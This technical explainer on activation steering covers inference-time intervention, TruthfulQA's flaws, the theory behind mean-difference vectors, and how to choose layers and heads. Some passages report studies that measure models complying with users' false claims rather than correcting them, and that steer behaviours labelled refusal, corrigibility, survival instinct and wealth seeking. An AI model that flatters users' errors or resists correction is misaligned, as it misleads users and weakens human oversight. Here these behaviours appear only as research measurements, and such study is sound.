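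Many of the improved answers are denials, which are often correct on a benchmark about misconceptions, so negation may be confounded with truth in the contrast set. In the answers analysed on the project page of *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026), 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, including the number of negations, hedging and length. It distinguished true from false answers 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions, and negation contributed most to this result.

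Namjoo and colleagues audited a version of the benchmark with one true and one false answer per question, and didn't test ITI. But Li and colleagues also took their groups from this benchmark, so their mean-difference vectors probably contain some negation as well as truth. Testing on held-out questions can't reveal this, because those questions have the same pattern.

Tests on other benchmarks are more informative here. Li and colleagues took the heads, directions and strength from TruthfulQA and applied them to LLaMA-7B without further tuning:

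| Benchmark | LLaMA-7B | With ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (queries typed into Google) | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| TriviaQA (questions by trivia enthusiasts) | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 35.7% | 40.2% |

For the first two benchmarks, GPT-4 wrote a plausible but false alternative to each correct answer, and the researchers checked whether LLaMA-7B assigned the correct answer a higher probability. The correct answers are mostly names and facts, so a tendency to say no should not help much. The gains are small, but two of them exceed the 3.1 points that ITI added on TruthfulQA's own multiple-choice track. This is evidence that the vectors capture something besides denial. ITI had its largest effect on answers the model wrote itself, but all three tests score fixed answers, so they don't show whether the model would write more truthfully about other subjects.

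### Extensions and replications

ITI became a common starting point for later work. Most direct successors keep the general procedure but change how they choose the heads or when they apply the shift. IBM includes ITI in a toolkit of steering methods, and IBM's *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)* explains that ITI edits a few heads in several layers, while some other methods shift the whole residual stream at one layer.

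*Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) replaces the linear probes with small neural networks and reads several tokens of each answer instead of only the last. On LLaMA-2-chat-7B, it scored 50.2% on MC1, the multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question, a relative improvement of 13% over the original ITI. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) ranks the heads of a vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5, by scores computed on Vicuna-7B, the language model it was built from. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) intervenes only on some answers and adapts the strength to each. Using more heads or greater strength still made answers truer but less informative.

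Tests on newer models have been less favourable to ITI itself. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, applied it to seven models from two families. They also tried another way of choosing heads, while still shifting them along mean-difference vectors. For each head they trained a small network that compresses the head's output into a sequence of discrete codes, then scored the head by how well these codes distinguished true answers from false ones. Their MC1 scores, in percent, were:

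| Model | No shift | ITI | Mean differences with REAL's heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.5 | 27.4 | 34.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.9 | 32.9 | 39.3 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 28.5 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.4 | 35.0 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 38.6 | 36.7 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5 | 30.7 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 40.2 | 24.5 | 44.4 |

ITI helped the three weakest models and lowered the scores of the other four. The share of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's written answers that a GPT-5-mini judge rated true also fell, from 76% to 57%. Zhan and colleagues suspect the cause is grouped-query attention, a design in newer models where several heads share part of their computation. Steering through heads can still work in these models, because REAL improved them with mean-difference vectors. The two methods chose almost entirely different heads in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which suggests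 that ITI's probes selected poor places to intervene. REAL also shifts its higher-scoring heads more strongly, so the choice of heads may not explain the whole difference.

*RealControlBench* (2026) describes how the ranking of heads failed on a task that required text to have a fixed ending. The probes of 650 heads classified every validation example correctly, but ITI needed only 48 heads, so the choice among the 650 depended on how the software broke ties. The steered model got 0% of the task right. A head can contain perfect information about a property without being a good place to control it, and an easy contrast set makes such heads harder to tell apart. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) replicates the original set-up on Alpaca-7B to examine whether the selected heads matter more than randomly chosen ones.

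Another replication found no benefit, but tested ITI less thoroughly. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which, unmodified, already gave true and informative answers to 61.1% of TruthfulQA questions. On the first 100 questions, the best ITI setting scored 56% and the unmodified model scored 58% in the same run, a difference within the noise. Sun also used his own implementation and only tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 5, well below the 15 that Li and colleagues chose. In the same study, asking the model to reason step by step raised the score by 12 points on 200 questions.

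Chen and colleagues tested whether ITI would make models correct a user's mistakes. They embedded false claims in routine requests, such as a writing task with formatting instructions. In all 134 requests, Qwen3.5-9B had gone along with a claim that it corrected when asked about it directly, so its correction rate started at 0%. ITI raised this to 12.7%, but adding an instruction to check facts instead raised it to 20.5%. For Llama 3.1 8B, ITI lowered the correction rate from 39.6% to 20.1%. It also made the text more repetitive and cut accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 21.4% to 10.0%.

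Chen and colleagues also built a mean-difference vector specifically for this behaviour, using activations from requests where the model had corrected the claim and requests where it had complied. Adding it to the residual stream raised Qwen3.5-9B's correction rate to 58.2%, but MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 77.6% to 61.0%. The weak result for ITI is therefore not evidence against the difference-of-means method itself. A vector for avoiding popular misconceptions may have little to do with whether a model interrupts a task to correct its user.

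### How researchers regard TruthfulQA now

TruthfulQA is still among the most cited tests of factual accuracy, but it has weaknesses that affect how to read the ITI results. *HalluLens* (2025) points to reference answers that are wrong or out of date. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) mentions evidence of contamination, meaning that the test questions have appeared in training data. Li and colleagues believed that LLaMA had not been trained on the questions, and its low starting score supports this. Contamination is a greater concern for newer models.

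The multiple-choice version also had many false options that paraphrase one another, so a model that sees the whole list can do well by picking the odd one out. The benchmark's creators responded in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* with a version that has one true and one false answer per question. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, and the creators concluded that models had not been exploiting the paraphrases much and that past results were probably valid. Li and colleagues scored each answer by its probability, without showing the model a list, so this shortcut doesn't affect their results.

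However, the new version has its own shortcuts. Namjoo and colleagues reached their 68.9% on this version using surface features. They also mention that a small language model fine-tuned on the answers reached 83% without seeing any questions. They removed the pairs that contributed most to the surface pattern, leaving 476 pairs on which their classifier does little better than chance.

Scores for written answers depend on the judge. OpenAI has withdrawn the models that served as the original judges, so later studies use others, which disagree widely. When Sun had three models judge the same answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they rated 61%, 51% and 39% of the answers both true and informative. This 22-point gap is larger than the 12 points that ITI added for LLaMA-7B, so scores from 2023 can't be compared with those from recent papers. Only comparisons with and without the shift under the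 same judge are meaningful, and even their direction can depend on the judge. In Sun's study, having the model criticise and revise its answers raised its score by 3.1 points under one judge and lowered it by 3.9 under another.

The benchmark has also become easier for the strongest models. In 2021, larger models tended to do worse because they were better at reproducing human misconceptions. By 2025, according to the benchmark's creators, the most capable models often scored highest, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level on the new version. They attribute part of this improvement to fine-tuning for truthfulness, which leaves ITI fewer errors to correct than it had in LLaMA-7B.

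## Why use the difference of means instead of a classifier's direction?

Li and colleagues got more truthful answers by steering with the mean-difference vector than with their linear probes' directions. A probe is trained to find the direction that best separates the two groups, but that direction is not always the best one for steering, as an example with two numbers per activation shows.

### Two stretched clouds of points

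Suppose the activations have two coordinates, with a mean of (0, 0) for texts without the property and (2, 2) for texts with it. In both groups, the first coordinate has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 1, and the two vary independently. The mean-difference vector is $\delta$ = (2, 2).

A good classifier gives the two numbers different weights. The group means differ by 2 on both, but this is only one standard deviation on the first number and two on the second. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for building a classifier, allows for this by multiplying the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ within the groups:

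$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The classifier's direction $w$ is about 31 degrees away from the mean difference $\delta$. If the clouds are normal distributions of equal size, a classifier using $w$ gets 87% of the points right and one using $\delta$ gets 81%.

Steering along $w$ from (0, 0) never reaches (2, 2). The closest point on that path is (0.59, 2.35), which is 1.46 away. The classifier gives this point the same score as (2, 2), so a researcher who looked only at the score would think the shift was complete. Adding $\delta$ moves the first mean exactly onto the second, so it also closes the gap between the two groups' average scores for every linear classifier, including $w$. Braun trained logistic-regression probes on his 36 datasets and found that adding the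 mean-difference vector to activations from the group without the behaviour also aligned them with the other group along the probe's direction.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes how a classifier's direction can mislead a researcher looking for the direction of truth. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not at right angles. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, improves its classification by tilting its weights away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the unrelated feature. The difference of means still points along the truth direction if the unrelated feature is equally common in true and false statements.

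Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that multiplying the classifier's weights $w$ by the covariance matrix gives the mean difference $\delta$. The weights are used to read the concept from activations, while $\delta$ describes how activations change with the concept. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, add that when a logistic-regression probe is trained from zero weights on groups of equal size, its first training step is exactly in the direction of $\delta$, though later steps can turn it away.

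How much the two directions differ depends on the data. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that the discriminant and the mean difference coincide only if the mean difference lies along one of the principal axes of the clouds, as it always does when the clouds are round. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports average cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.99 between logistic-regression and mean-difference directions for compassion in two models. At 0.99, the choice of direction hardly matters. For honesty, the averages were 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the groups overlapped more.

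Im and Li also prove that the mean difference is the fixed shift that leaves the smallest average squared distance between the activations of matched pairs. If $d$ is the difference between the two activations of a pair, the average squared distance after a shift $v$ is $\mathbb{E}\lVert d - v\rVert^2$. Its gradient is $2(v - \mathbb{E}[d])$, which is zero only when $v$ is the mean of the differences. This holds for any dataset, but a shift that leaves a larger distance could still change the model's output more.

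### The worst-case argument

Nora Belrose gives a stronger reason on the blog of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. A researcher who labels texts as true or false doesn't know exactly which concept the model uses. It might be truth, or something correlated with truth, such as what most people believe. Belrose assumes that the model reads its own concept from the activation $x$ with some linear predictor

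$$\eta(x) = \beta^\top x + \alpha$$

whose weights $\beta$ are unknown. The only other assumption about $\eta$ is that it predicts the researcher's labels better than any constant guess, which gives every text the same score. Belrose calls such a predictor admissible. The first theorem states that every admissible predictor has a positive inner product with the mean difference, so $\beta^\top\delta > 0$.

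The proof works for any loss that is convex and never rises when a score moves towards the correct label. Cross-entropy is one example. Suppose that $\beta^\top\delta$ were zero or negative:

1. Because $\eta$ is linear, the average scores of the two groups differ by $\beta^\top\delta$. The texts with the property would therefore score no higher on average than those without it.
2. Replace each text's score with the average for its group. This can't raise the average loss, because with a convex loss, the loss at an average score is never greater than the average of the losses.
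3. Replace both group averages with the overall average, which lies between them. The scores of texts with the property rise or stay the same, and those of the other texts fall or stay the same. Neither change can raise the loss.
4. All texts now have the same score, so this constant guess does at least as well as $\eta$. That contradicts the assumption that $\eta$ beats every constant guess.

Adding $a\delta$ to an activation changes the prediction by $a\,\beta^\top\delta$. If $a$ is positive, the prediction moves in the intended direction whichever admissible predictor the model uses.

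No other direction has this guarantee. Belrose's second theorem is a converse. Any $\beta$ with a positive inner product with $\delta$ becomes admissible after suitable rescaling and the addition of a constant. In the example, suppose the model predicts the concept using $\beta$ = (5, −2). Its inner product with the mean difference is 6, and with a suitable threshold it classifies about 62% of the points correctly. But its inner product with the discriminant direction (0.5, 2) is −1.5, so steering along the classifier's direction would move this model's prediction the wrong way. Every direction except that of the mean difference has some admissible predictor for which this happens, so the mean difference is the best choice in the worst case, which is the third theorem.

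### How much does the guarantee cover?

The theorems guarantee the sign of the effect but not its size. Averaging any admissible predictor's score with that of the best constant guess gives a predictor that still beats the constant, because the loss is convex, but the shift moves its score only half as far. Repeating this makes the effect arbitrarily small, so the theorems guarantee no minimum effect above zero. The mean difference is still the best direction in the worst case, because its worst-case effect approaches zero while every other direction's is negative.

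The argument also assumes that the researcher doesn't know $\beta$, which describes how the model reads the concept. If they did, the most effective shift of a given length would be along $\beta$ itself. Suppose the model in the example read the concept with the discriminant weights (0.5, 2). A shift of length 1 would then raise the score by 2.06 along the classifier's direction, slightly more than the 1.77 along the mean difference.

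A further assumption is that the model reads the concept linearly. Attention and MLPs are not linear, so this can only be an approximation, and it may fail when the shift is large.

The guarantee also applies to confounds. In the earlier restaurant example, a linear restaurant detector would predict the labels better than a constant guess, so adding the mean difference must raise the detector's score.

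### Erasing a concept

The same direction appears in concept erasure, which removes information about a concept from activations. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that a linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the groups have different means. The averaging argument above proves half of this. If the means are equal, replacing each score with its group average leaves only a constant guess.

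For a concept with two values, neutralising only the mean-difference direction therefore removes all linearly available information. Removing the classifier's direction instead leaves some of that information in place. In the example, projecting out (0.5, 2) leaves the two means 1.46 apart, and a new classifier can still sort about 65% of the points correctly.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible in mean squared distance. With $\mu$ for the overall mean and $w$ for the discriminant direction, its formula for a two-valued concept reduces to

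$$r(x) = x - \frac{w^\top(x-\mu)}{w^\top\delta}\,\delta$$

In the formula for the best eraser, the fraction uses the classifier's direction to measure how much of the concept an activation contains. The formula then subtracts that amount along the mean difference, which moves both group means in the example to (1, 1).

In another blog post, EleutherAI describes a version for texts with known labels. When the groups are the same size, it adds half the mean difference to activations without the property and subtracts half from those with it. Steering instead shifts both groups in the same direction.

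Both methods erase only linear information. The post warns that a nonlinear network may even detect the concept more easily after erasure with the version that uses labels, because that edit depends on the label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that equal means also leave some information in the ranking of scores. For example, if one group has scores of 0, 0 and 3 and the other has 1, 1 and 1, both average 1, but a text from the second group scores higher than one from the first two times out of three.

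### True and false statements

The theory doesn't predict the size of the effect, so researchers have to measure it. Marks and Tegmark measured it with simple factual statements, such as claims that a city is in a certain country. They trained logistic-regression and mean-difference probes on Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, then tested the directions on statements about what Spanish words mean. Each prompt contained two labelled examples and a third statement for the model to label TRUE or FALSE. They added the direction to the residual stream at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it at the end of a true one.

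Each direction's score measures how far it moved the model's answer. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones, or the reverse.

| Training statements | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
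| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Number comparisons, both ways | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Number comparisons, both ways | Mean difference | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy doesn't explain the gap. The mean difference had a large advantage in the smaller model. In the larger model, the advantage was mostly small, and logistic regression did better at making the model treat true statements as false in two of the three cases shown.

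Part of the gap may come from the lengths of the vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it raised the average false statement's score on that direction's own probe to the average true statement's score. This makes the length of the logistic-regression vector equal to the length of the mean difference times the cosine similarity between the two. If that similarity were 0.3, the logistic-regression vector would be less than a third as long as the mean difference. The experiment therefore compares the two methods with their scaling included, rather than the two directions at equal strength.

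As a control, Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes detected truth poorly across the test sets, but in the 13B model their mean-difference direction still scored 0.70 for making the model treat false statements as true. The researchers suggest that this worked because truth and probability correlate strongly in the Spanish statements.

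### Four directions on seven behaviours

Im and Li compared four kinds of direction on seven behaviours, including refusal, corrigibility and wealth seeking. They used a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters and added every vector to the residual stream at layer 13. The first two kinds were the mean difference and the weights of a logistic-regression classifier. The other two came from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. One was the first component of the differences within pairs, and the other was the first component of all the activations.

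In the multiple-choice tests, they chose the strength for each vector on validation questions. For open-ended answers, GPT-4 rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour on a ten-point scale, and the effect is the difference in rating between adding and subtracting the vector. Averaged over the seven behaviours, the results were:

| Direction | Accuracy when added | Accuracy when subtracted (lower is better) | Open-ended effect |
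|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 75% | 18% | 1.09 |
| Classifier | 57% | 28% | 1.65 |
| Component of differences | 53% | 41% | −0.05 |
| Component of activations | 53% | 45% | 0.24 |

The mean difference worked best for all seven behaviours in both multiple-choice tests. In open-ended answers, it worked best for four, and the classifier's direction worked best for corrigibility, survival instinct and wealth seeking. The classifier's direction had a higher average effect on open-ended answers, mainly because its effect on corrigibility was 7.58 points, compared with 2.28 for the mean difference.

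Differences in vector length also complicate this comparison. For corrigibility, Im and Li found that the classifier's vector pointed in a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter, and they tried no multiplier above 3. A larger multiplier might have closed some of the gap in the multiple-choice tests.

Principal components fail for a simpler reason. Principal component analysis subtracts the average before finding the directions of greatest variation, so applying it to differences within pairs removes the shift that steering needs. If all pairs differed by the same vector, no variation would remain and the component would be undefined. With randomly matched pairs in the two-number example, the component is (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from the mean difference. A principal component also has no natural sign, since $v$ and $-v$ are equally valid. *EasySteer* (2025), which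 presents a software framework for steering, flips the component if texts with the property score lower on it than the other texts do.

Im and Li found one clear drawback of the mean difference. On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the answer showing the behaviour, adding the mean-difference vector lowered that answer's average probability by 7 to 53 percentage points across the seven behaviours, while adding the classifier's vector raised it for all seven. A shift meant to move activations from one group to the other moves those already in the second group past it, as when (2, 2) becomes (4, 4) in the example.

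### Where the mean difference loses

Sadeghi and Becker tested directions between the two extremes, and compared them at an equal side effect instead of at an equal or tuned strength. They defined a family of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the covariance adjustment is strong and the direction is close to a classifier's. As $\lambda$ grows, it turns towards the mean difference. In the two-number example, setting $\lambda$ to 2.5, the average variance, reduces the angle from 31 to 17 degrees.

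The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, with TruthfulQA for truthfulness and Yelp reviews for sentiment. They compared 14 directions at the strengths that produced the same KL divergence on neutral sentences, so that no direction would do better just by disturbing the model more. In all six combinations of model and concept, directions with $\lambda$ near the average variance were best for classification. With these directions, a random text with the property scored higher than one without it 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the mean difference. The best directions for steering were always closer to the mean difference.

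For truthfulness, no direction was clearly better than the mean difference, and the direction at the average variance had 21 to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. But for sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27 to 56% on held-out reviews.

This gain depended on the texts used to compute the sentiment directions. The researchers had used longer extracts of reviews, then steered prompts made of a review's first 24 words and an unfinished closing sentence. When they computed the directions from such prompts instead, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The mean difference is therefore harder to beat when the contrast set resembles the text to be steered.

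Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found a similar middle ground for a property with many values, the birth year of a named person. They fitted linear regressions to the activations of 8,000 names in Llama 2 7B, with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. Along each principal component of the activations, the regression's weight is

$$\frac{\text{covariance with birth year}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

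where $n$ is the number of names. Without a penalty, a component with tiny variance can get a huge weight because of a chance correlation, even if the model makes no use of it. With a very large penalty, only the covariance affects the direction. For a two-valued label, the covariance is proportional to the mean difference, so this limit is its counterpart.

The researchers tested a direction by replacing one person's coordinate along it with another's and checking whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. Without a penalty, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The best penalty reduced it to 7.1, and a direction trained specifically for this test reduced it to 6.4. Penalties larger than the best one made the swaps less accurate. This experiment swaps coordinates instead of adding a fixed vector, but it agrees with the sentiment result that partly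 accounting for covariance can help.

The choice of token can matter more than the method used to compute the direction. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested vectors for about a hundred fears, such as a fear of marriage. The vectors worked in 75% of cases when the researchers read activations at one token of the chat format and in about 10% when they read them at another. Those vectors came from a nonlinear classifier, but the researchers saw a similar trend with the mean difference and three other methods.

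Sometimes neither the mean difference nor a classifier's direction works. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model to solve arithmetic puzzles by searching and backtracking. By the end of a solution, a linear probe could rank correct attempts above incorrect ones 94% of the time. The researchers then steered the model with the probe's weights, the mean difference, and a vector optimised directly to make correct answers more likely, but none of the three consistently improved its reasoning.

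## Where in the model should the vector be added?

A researcher has to choose a layer, a set of tokens, and a component, which is either the residual stream or the output of individual attention heads. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the vector to the residual stream at one middle layer, at every token after the user's prompt. Inference-time intervention (ITI) shifts the outputs of 48 heads spread over several layers.

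### Why middle layers usually work best

Early layers may not represent the concept yet. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations of their contrast sets, the two groups separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through Llama 2. The change was often sudden. In the 32-layer 7B chat model, the two groups for refusal were visibly separate at layer 10 but not at layer 9. A mean difference taken before the groups separate captures little of the behaviour.

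In a late layer the concept is present, but few layers remain to turn the shift into different text. Panickssery and colleagues took vectors from layer 13 and added them at other layers. The vectors also worked at earlier layers, sometimes better than at layer 13, but their effect dropped steeply around layer 17. The researchers suggest that by then the model has already used the information, so changing it no longer has the same result. The success at earlier layers suggests that steering there is difficult partly because it is hard to compute a good vector from those layers. The vectors may also have worked well there because activations grow larger in magnitude with depth, so a vector of fixed length is a relatively larger shift early on.

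"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" tested every layer by computing a vector there, adding and subtracting it, and measuring the effect on 50 held-out questions for each behaviour. Layer 13 and its neighbours had the largest effects in the 7B model. In the 13B model, which has 40 layers, the best layer was usually 14 or 15. The multiplier was the same at every layer, and the paper acknowledges that some layers might have done better with a different one.

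In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested steering at every layer of the 7B, 13B and 70B models and found that its effect on refusal, the only behavior they tested, peaked at about 40% of the depth. The peak effect was smaller in larger models, and they suspect that the additional computation after the vector is added weakens its effect. If so, adding a vector too early would also make steering less effective.

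### The best layer for a probe can be a poor one for steering

The layer where a probe reads a concept most accurately isn't necessarily the best layer for steering. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this with emotions in three models that process text, audio and images. On a scale from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last, the best layer for reading emotion ranged from 0.29 to 1.00 across the models, while the best layer for steering stayed between 0.48 and 0.74. In one model the best layer for reading came before the best layer for steering, so steering a fixed distance before the best reading layer wouldn't work either.

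In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, whose 28 layers are numbered from 0 to 27, they added a vector for joy while the model answered 30 neutral prompts. The vector was a mean difference with the two main directions of variation in the data removed. A separate classifier estimated the probability that each text expressed joy:

| Layers shifted | Change in probability of joy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.55 | 0.39 to 0.69 |
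| 18 | +0.15 | 0.00 to 0.31 |
| 27 (best for the probe) | +0.02 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

At layer 27, a random direction had the same effect as the joy vector. This is the last layer, so almost no computation remained to act on the shift. Wang and colleagues report a 26-fold difference in effect, but that compares four layers with one. Layer 18 alone had about seven times the effect of layer 27, and its interval just includes zero.

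### How researchers choose a layer

The most direct method is to steer at each candidate layer and measure the effect. A researcher should choose the layer on one set of held-out prompts and report the effect on another, because the best of 32 noisy results usually looks better than it is. Panickssery and colleagues used the same 50 questions for both, but the results agreed across behaviours, so layer 13 is unlikely to have scored best by chance.

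In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) wanted to steer 67 behaviours at a single layer in each model, so that they could compare the side effects. For Gemma-3-4B, they used a blinded judge, which was not told which texts came from the steered model. A layer passed only if the judge picked the texts steered there, more often than chance, as the ones showing the behaviour. They then chose a layer from the range that passed. For Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, they instead steered at several middle layers and measured how steeply the behaviour's score rose with steering strength.

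In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) used a probe to help choose a layer for controlling whether Llama 3.3 70B answers a request or replies with a clarifying question. The probe's accuracy rose from 63% at layer 0 to 74% at layer 20, then stayed between 83% and 87% from layer 36 to layer 76. Since accuracy varied little across those later layers, he didn't choose by accuracy alone, and picked layer 40 because it leaves half the network to act on the shift. At the highest strength, the share of clarifying questions on 50 test prompts rose from 40% to 86%. He didn't steer at other layers for comparison, so layer 40 may not be the best one.

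These procedures led to similar depths:

| Study | Model | Chosen layer | Layers in total | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 13 | 32 | 41% |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 13B Chat | 14 or 15 | 40 | 35–38% |
| Ong and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 16 | 34 | 47% |
| Ong and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | 22 | 48 | 46% |
| Ong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 28 | 46% |
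| Jalal-Kamali | Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 80 | 50% |

A full sweep is slow because the best strength can differ between layers. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested 22 layers at five strengths, which takes 110 runs per behaviour. They then tried to predict the best layers from the activations that a researcher has already saved to compute the vector. For each layer, they projected these activations onto the mean-difference direction and calculated

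$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

Here $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average positions of the two groups along that direction, and $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are their variances. A high $d'$ means the groups lie far apart compared with their spread. For the two stretched clouds in the previous section, the means are 2.83 apart and the standard deviation along the line between them is 1.58, so $d'$ is about 1.8.

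The researchers tested this shortcut on five behaviours in three models, using multiple-choice questions. Steering at the layer with the highest $d'$ took five runs and gave a median of 83% of the improvement from the best layer. Trying the top three layers and keeping the best on validation questions took 15 runs and gave 97%. The shortcut worked less well for hallucination. In Gemma-2-9B, the top three layers raised the share of answers showing hallucination from 32% to 76%, while the full sweep reached 96%. For written answers, the top three layers gave a median of 90 to 100% of the best improvement, depending on whether they computed the vector from all the tokens of sample answers, the last token of each answer, or the last token before the answer.

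The success of $d'$ seems to conflict with the failure of probes in the emotion experiment, since both measure how well activations separate. But a probe can use any direction that separates the groups, whereas $d'$ measures separation only along the direction that the researcher will add. Hundia and colleagues also left out the first ten layers and still tested the three layers with the highest $d'$ by steering. The two studies used different models and behaviours, so we can't tell from them which of these differences matters.

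*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes another shortcut for properties that correspond to one correct token, such as the answer to a sum. It applies the model's output vectors to the residual stream at each layer, as if that layer were the last, and checks whether the correct token gets the highest score. On five kinds of task, the correct token never scored highest in layers 0 to 15, but abruptly began to do so between layers 18 and 24. The paper's steering tests used Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, so this measure leads to much later layers than those used in the studies in the table. Hundia and colleagues point out that such a measure can't be applied to sycophancy or corrigibility, which have no single correct token.

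### The residual stream or selected heads?

Shifting heads also shifts the residual stream, but it lets a researcher choose which heads to shift. To test whether this selectivity helped ITI, Li and colleagues compared the method with two alternatives on LLaMA-7B.

In one alternative, they shifted all 1,024 heads. In the other, they joined the outputs of all the heads into one long vector and trained a single probe on it. They then shifted only the coordinates with the largest weights in this probe, wherever these were, choosing as many coordinates as 48 heads contain. The probe classified 84.4% of held-out answers correctly, slightly more than the probe for the best single head. Each method used its own best strength:

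| What they shifted | Strength | True\*informative | True | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 2.16 |
| All heads | 5 | 35.4% | 37.1% | 2.19 |
| Individual coordinates | 15 | 39.2% | 55.3% | 4.01 |
| Selected heads | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 2.41 |

Shifting individual coordinates produced the most true answers but badly damaged the model. Its perplexity on ordinary text rose from about 9 to 55, and only about 71% of its answers were informative, compared with 94% for selected heads. Shifting all heads did little damage, but it worked best at a quarter of the best strength for selected heads and improved the answers less. Selected heads beat individual coordinates by only 3.1 points on the main score, which is within the variation between runs, but the difference in cross-entropy is much clearer.

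This experiment supports shifting a limited number of whole heads, but it doesn't show that probe accuracy is the best way to choose them. In newer models, selecting heads with REAL gave an almost entirely different set and better results. Li and colleagues also didn't compare shifting selected heads with shifting the whole residual stream at one layer. Panickssery and colleagues present shifting the residual stream as simpler because it requires no search for heads.

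### Which tokens?

The model predicts the first word of its answer from the last token of the prompt, so adding the vector only from the first generated token onward cannot change that word. In their multiple-choice tests, Hundia and colleagues end the prompt with an opening bracket and add the vector at that bracket, from which the model predicts the answer letter. This single addition is enough for a one-letter answer, but in a longer answer it can affect later words only through attention and through the words it has already changed.

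*Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) adds the vector at the newest token at every step, starting with the last token of the prompt. Ong and colleagues add it at every token of the prompt and the answer, as does Jalal-Kamali. Unlike steering only after the prompt, this also changes how the model processes the request.

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* compares steering the whole text with steering only the prompt. The table gives true\*informative scores on TruthfulQA for Mean-AcT, an existing method based on mean differences, and HiDRA, the paper's own method, which adds the difference in a larger, nonlinear space.

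| Model and method | No shift | Prompt only | Prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Mean-AcT | 38.5% | 39.0% | 40.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, HiDRA | 38.5% | 42.7% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, Mean-AcT | 34.9% | 35.0% | 37.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, HiDRA | 34.9% | 36.8% | 39.1% |

Steering the answer as well helped in three of the four cases, but the test used only about 40 questions, so one answer can change the score by up to 2.5 points, about the size of the largest difference.

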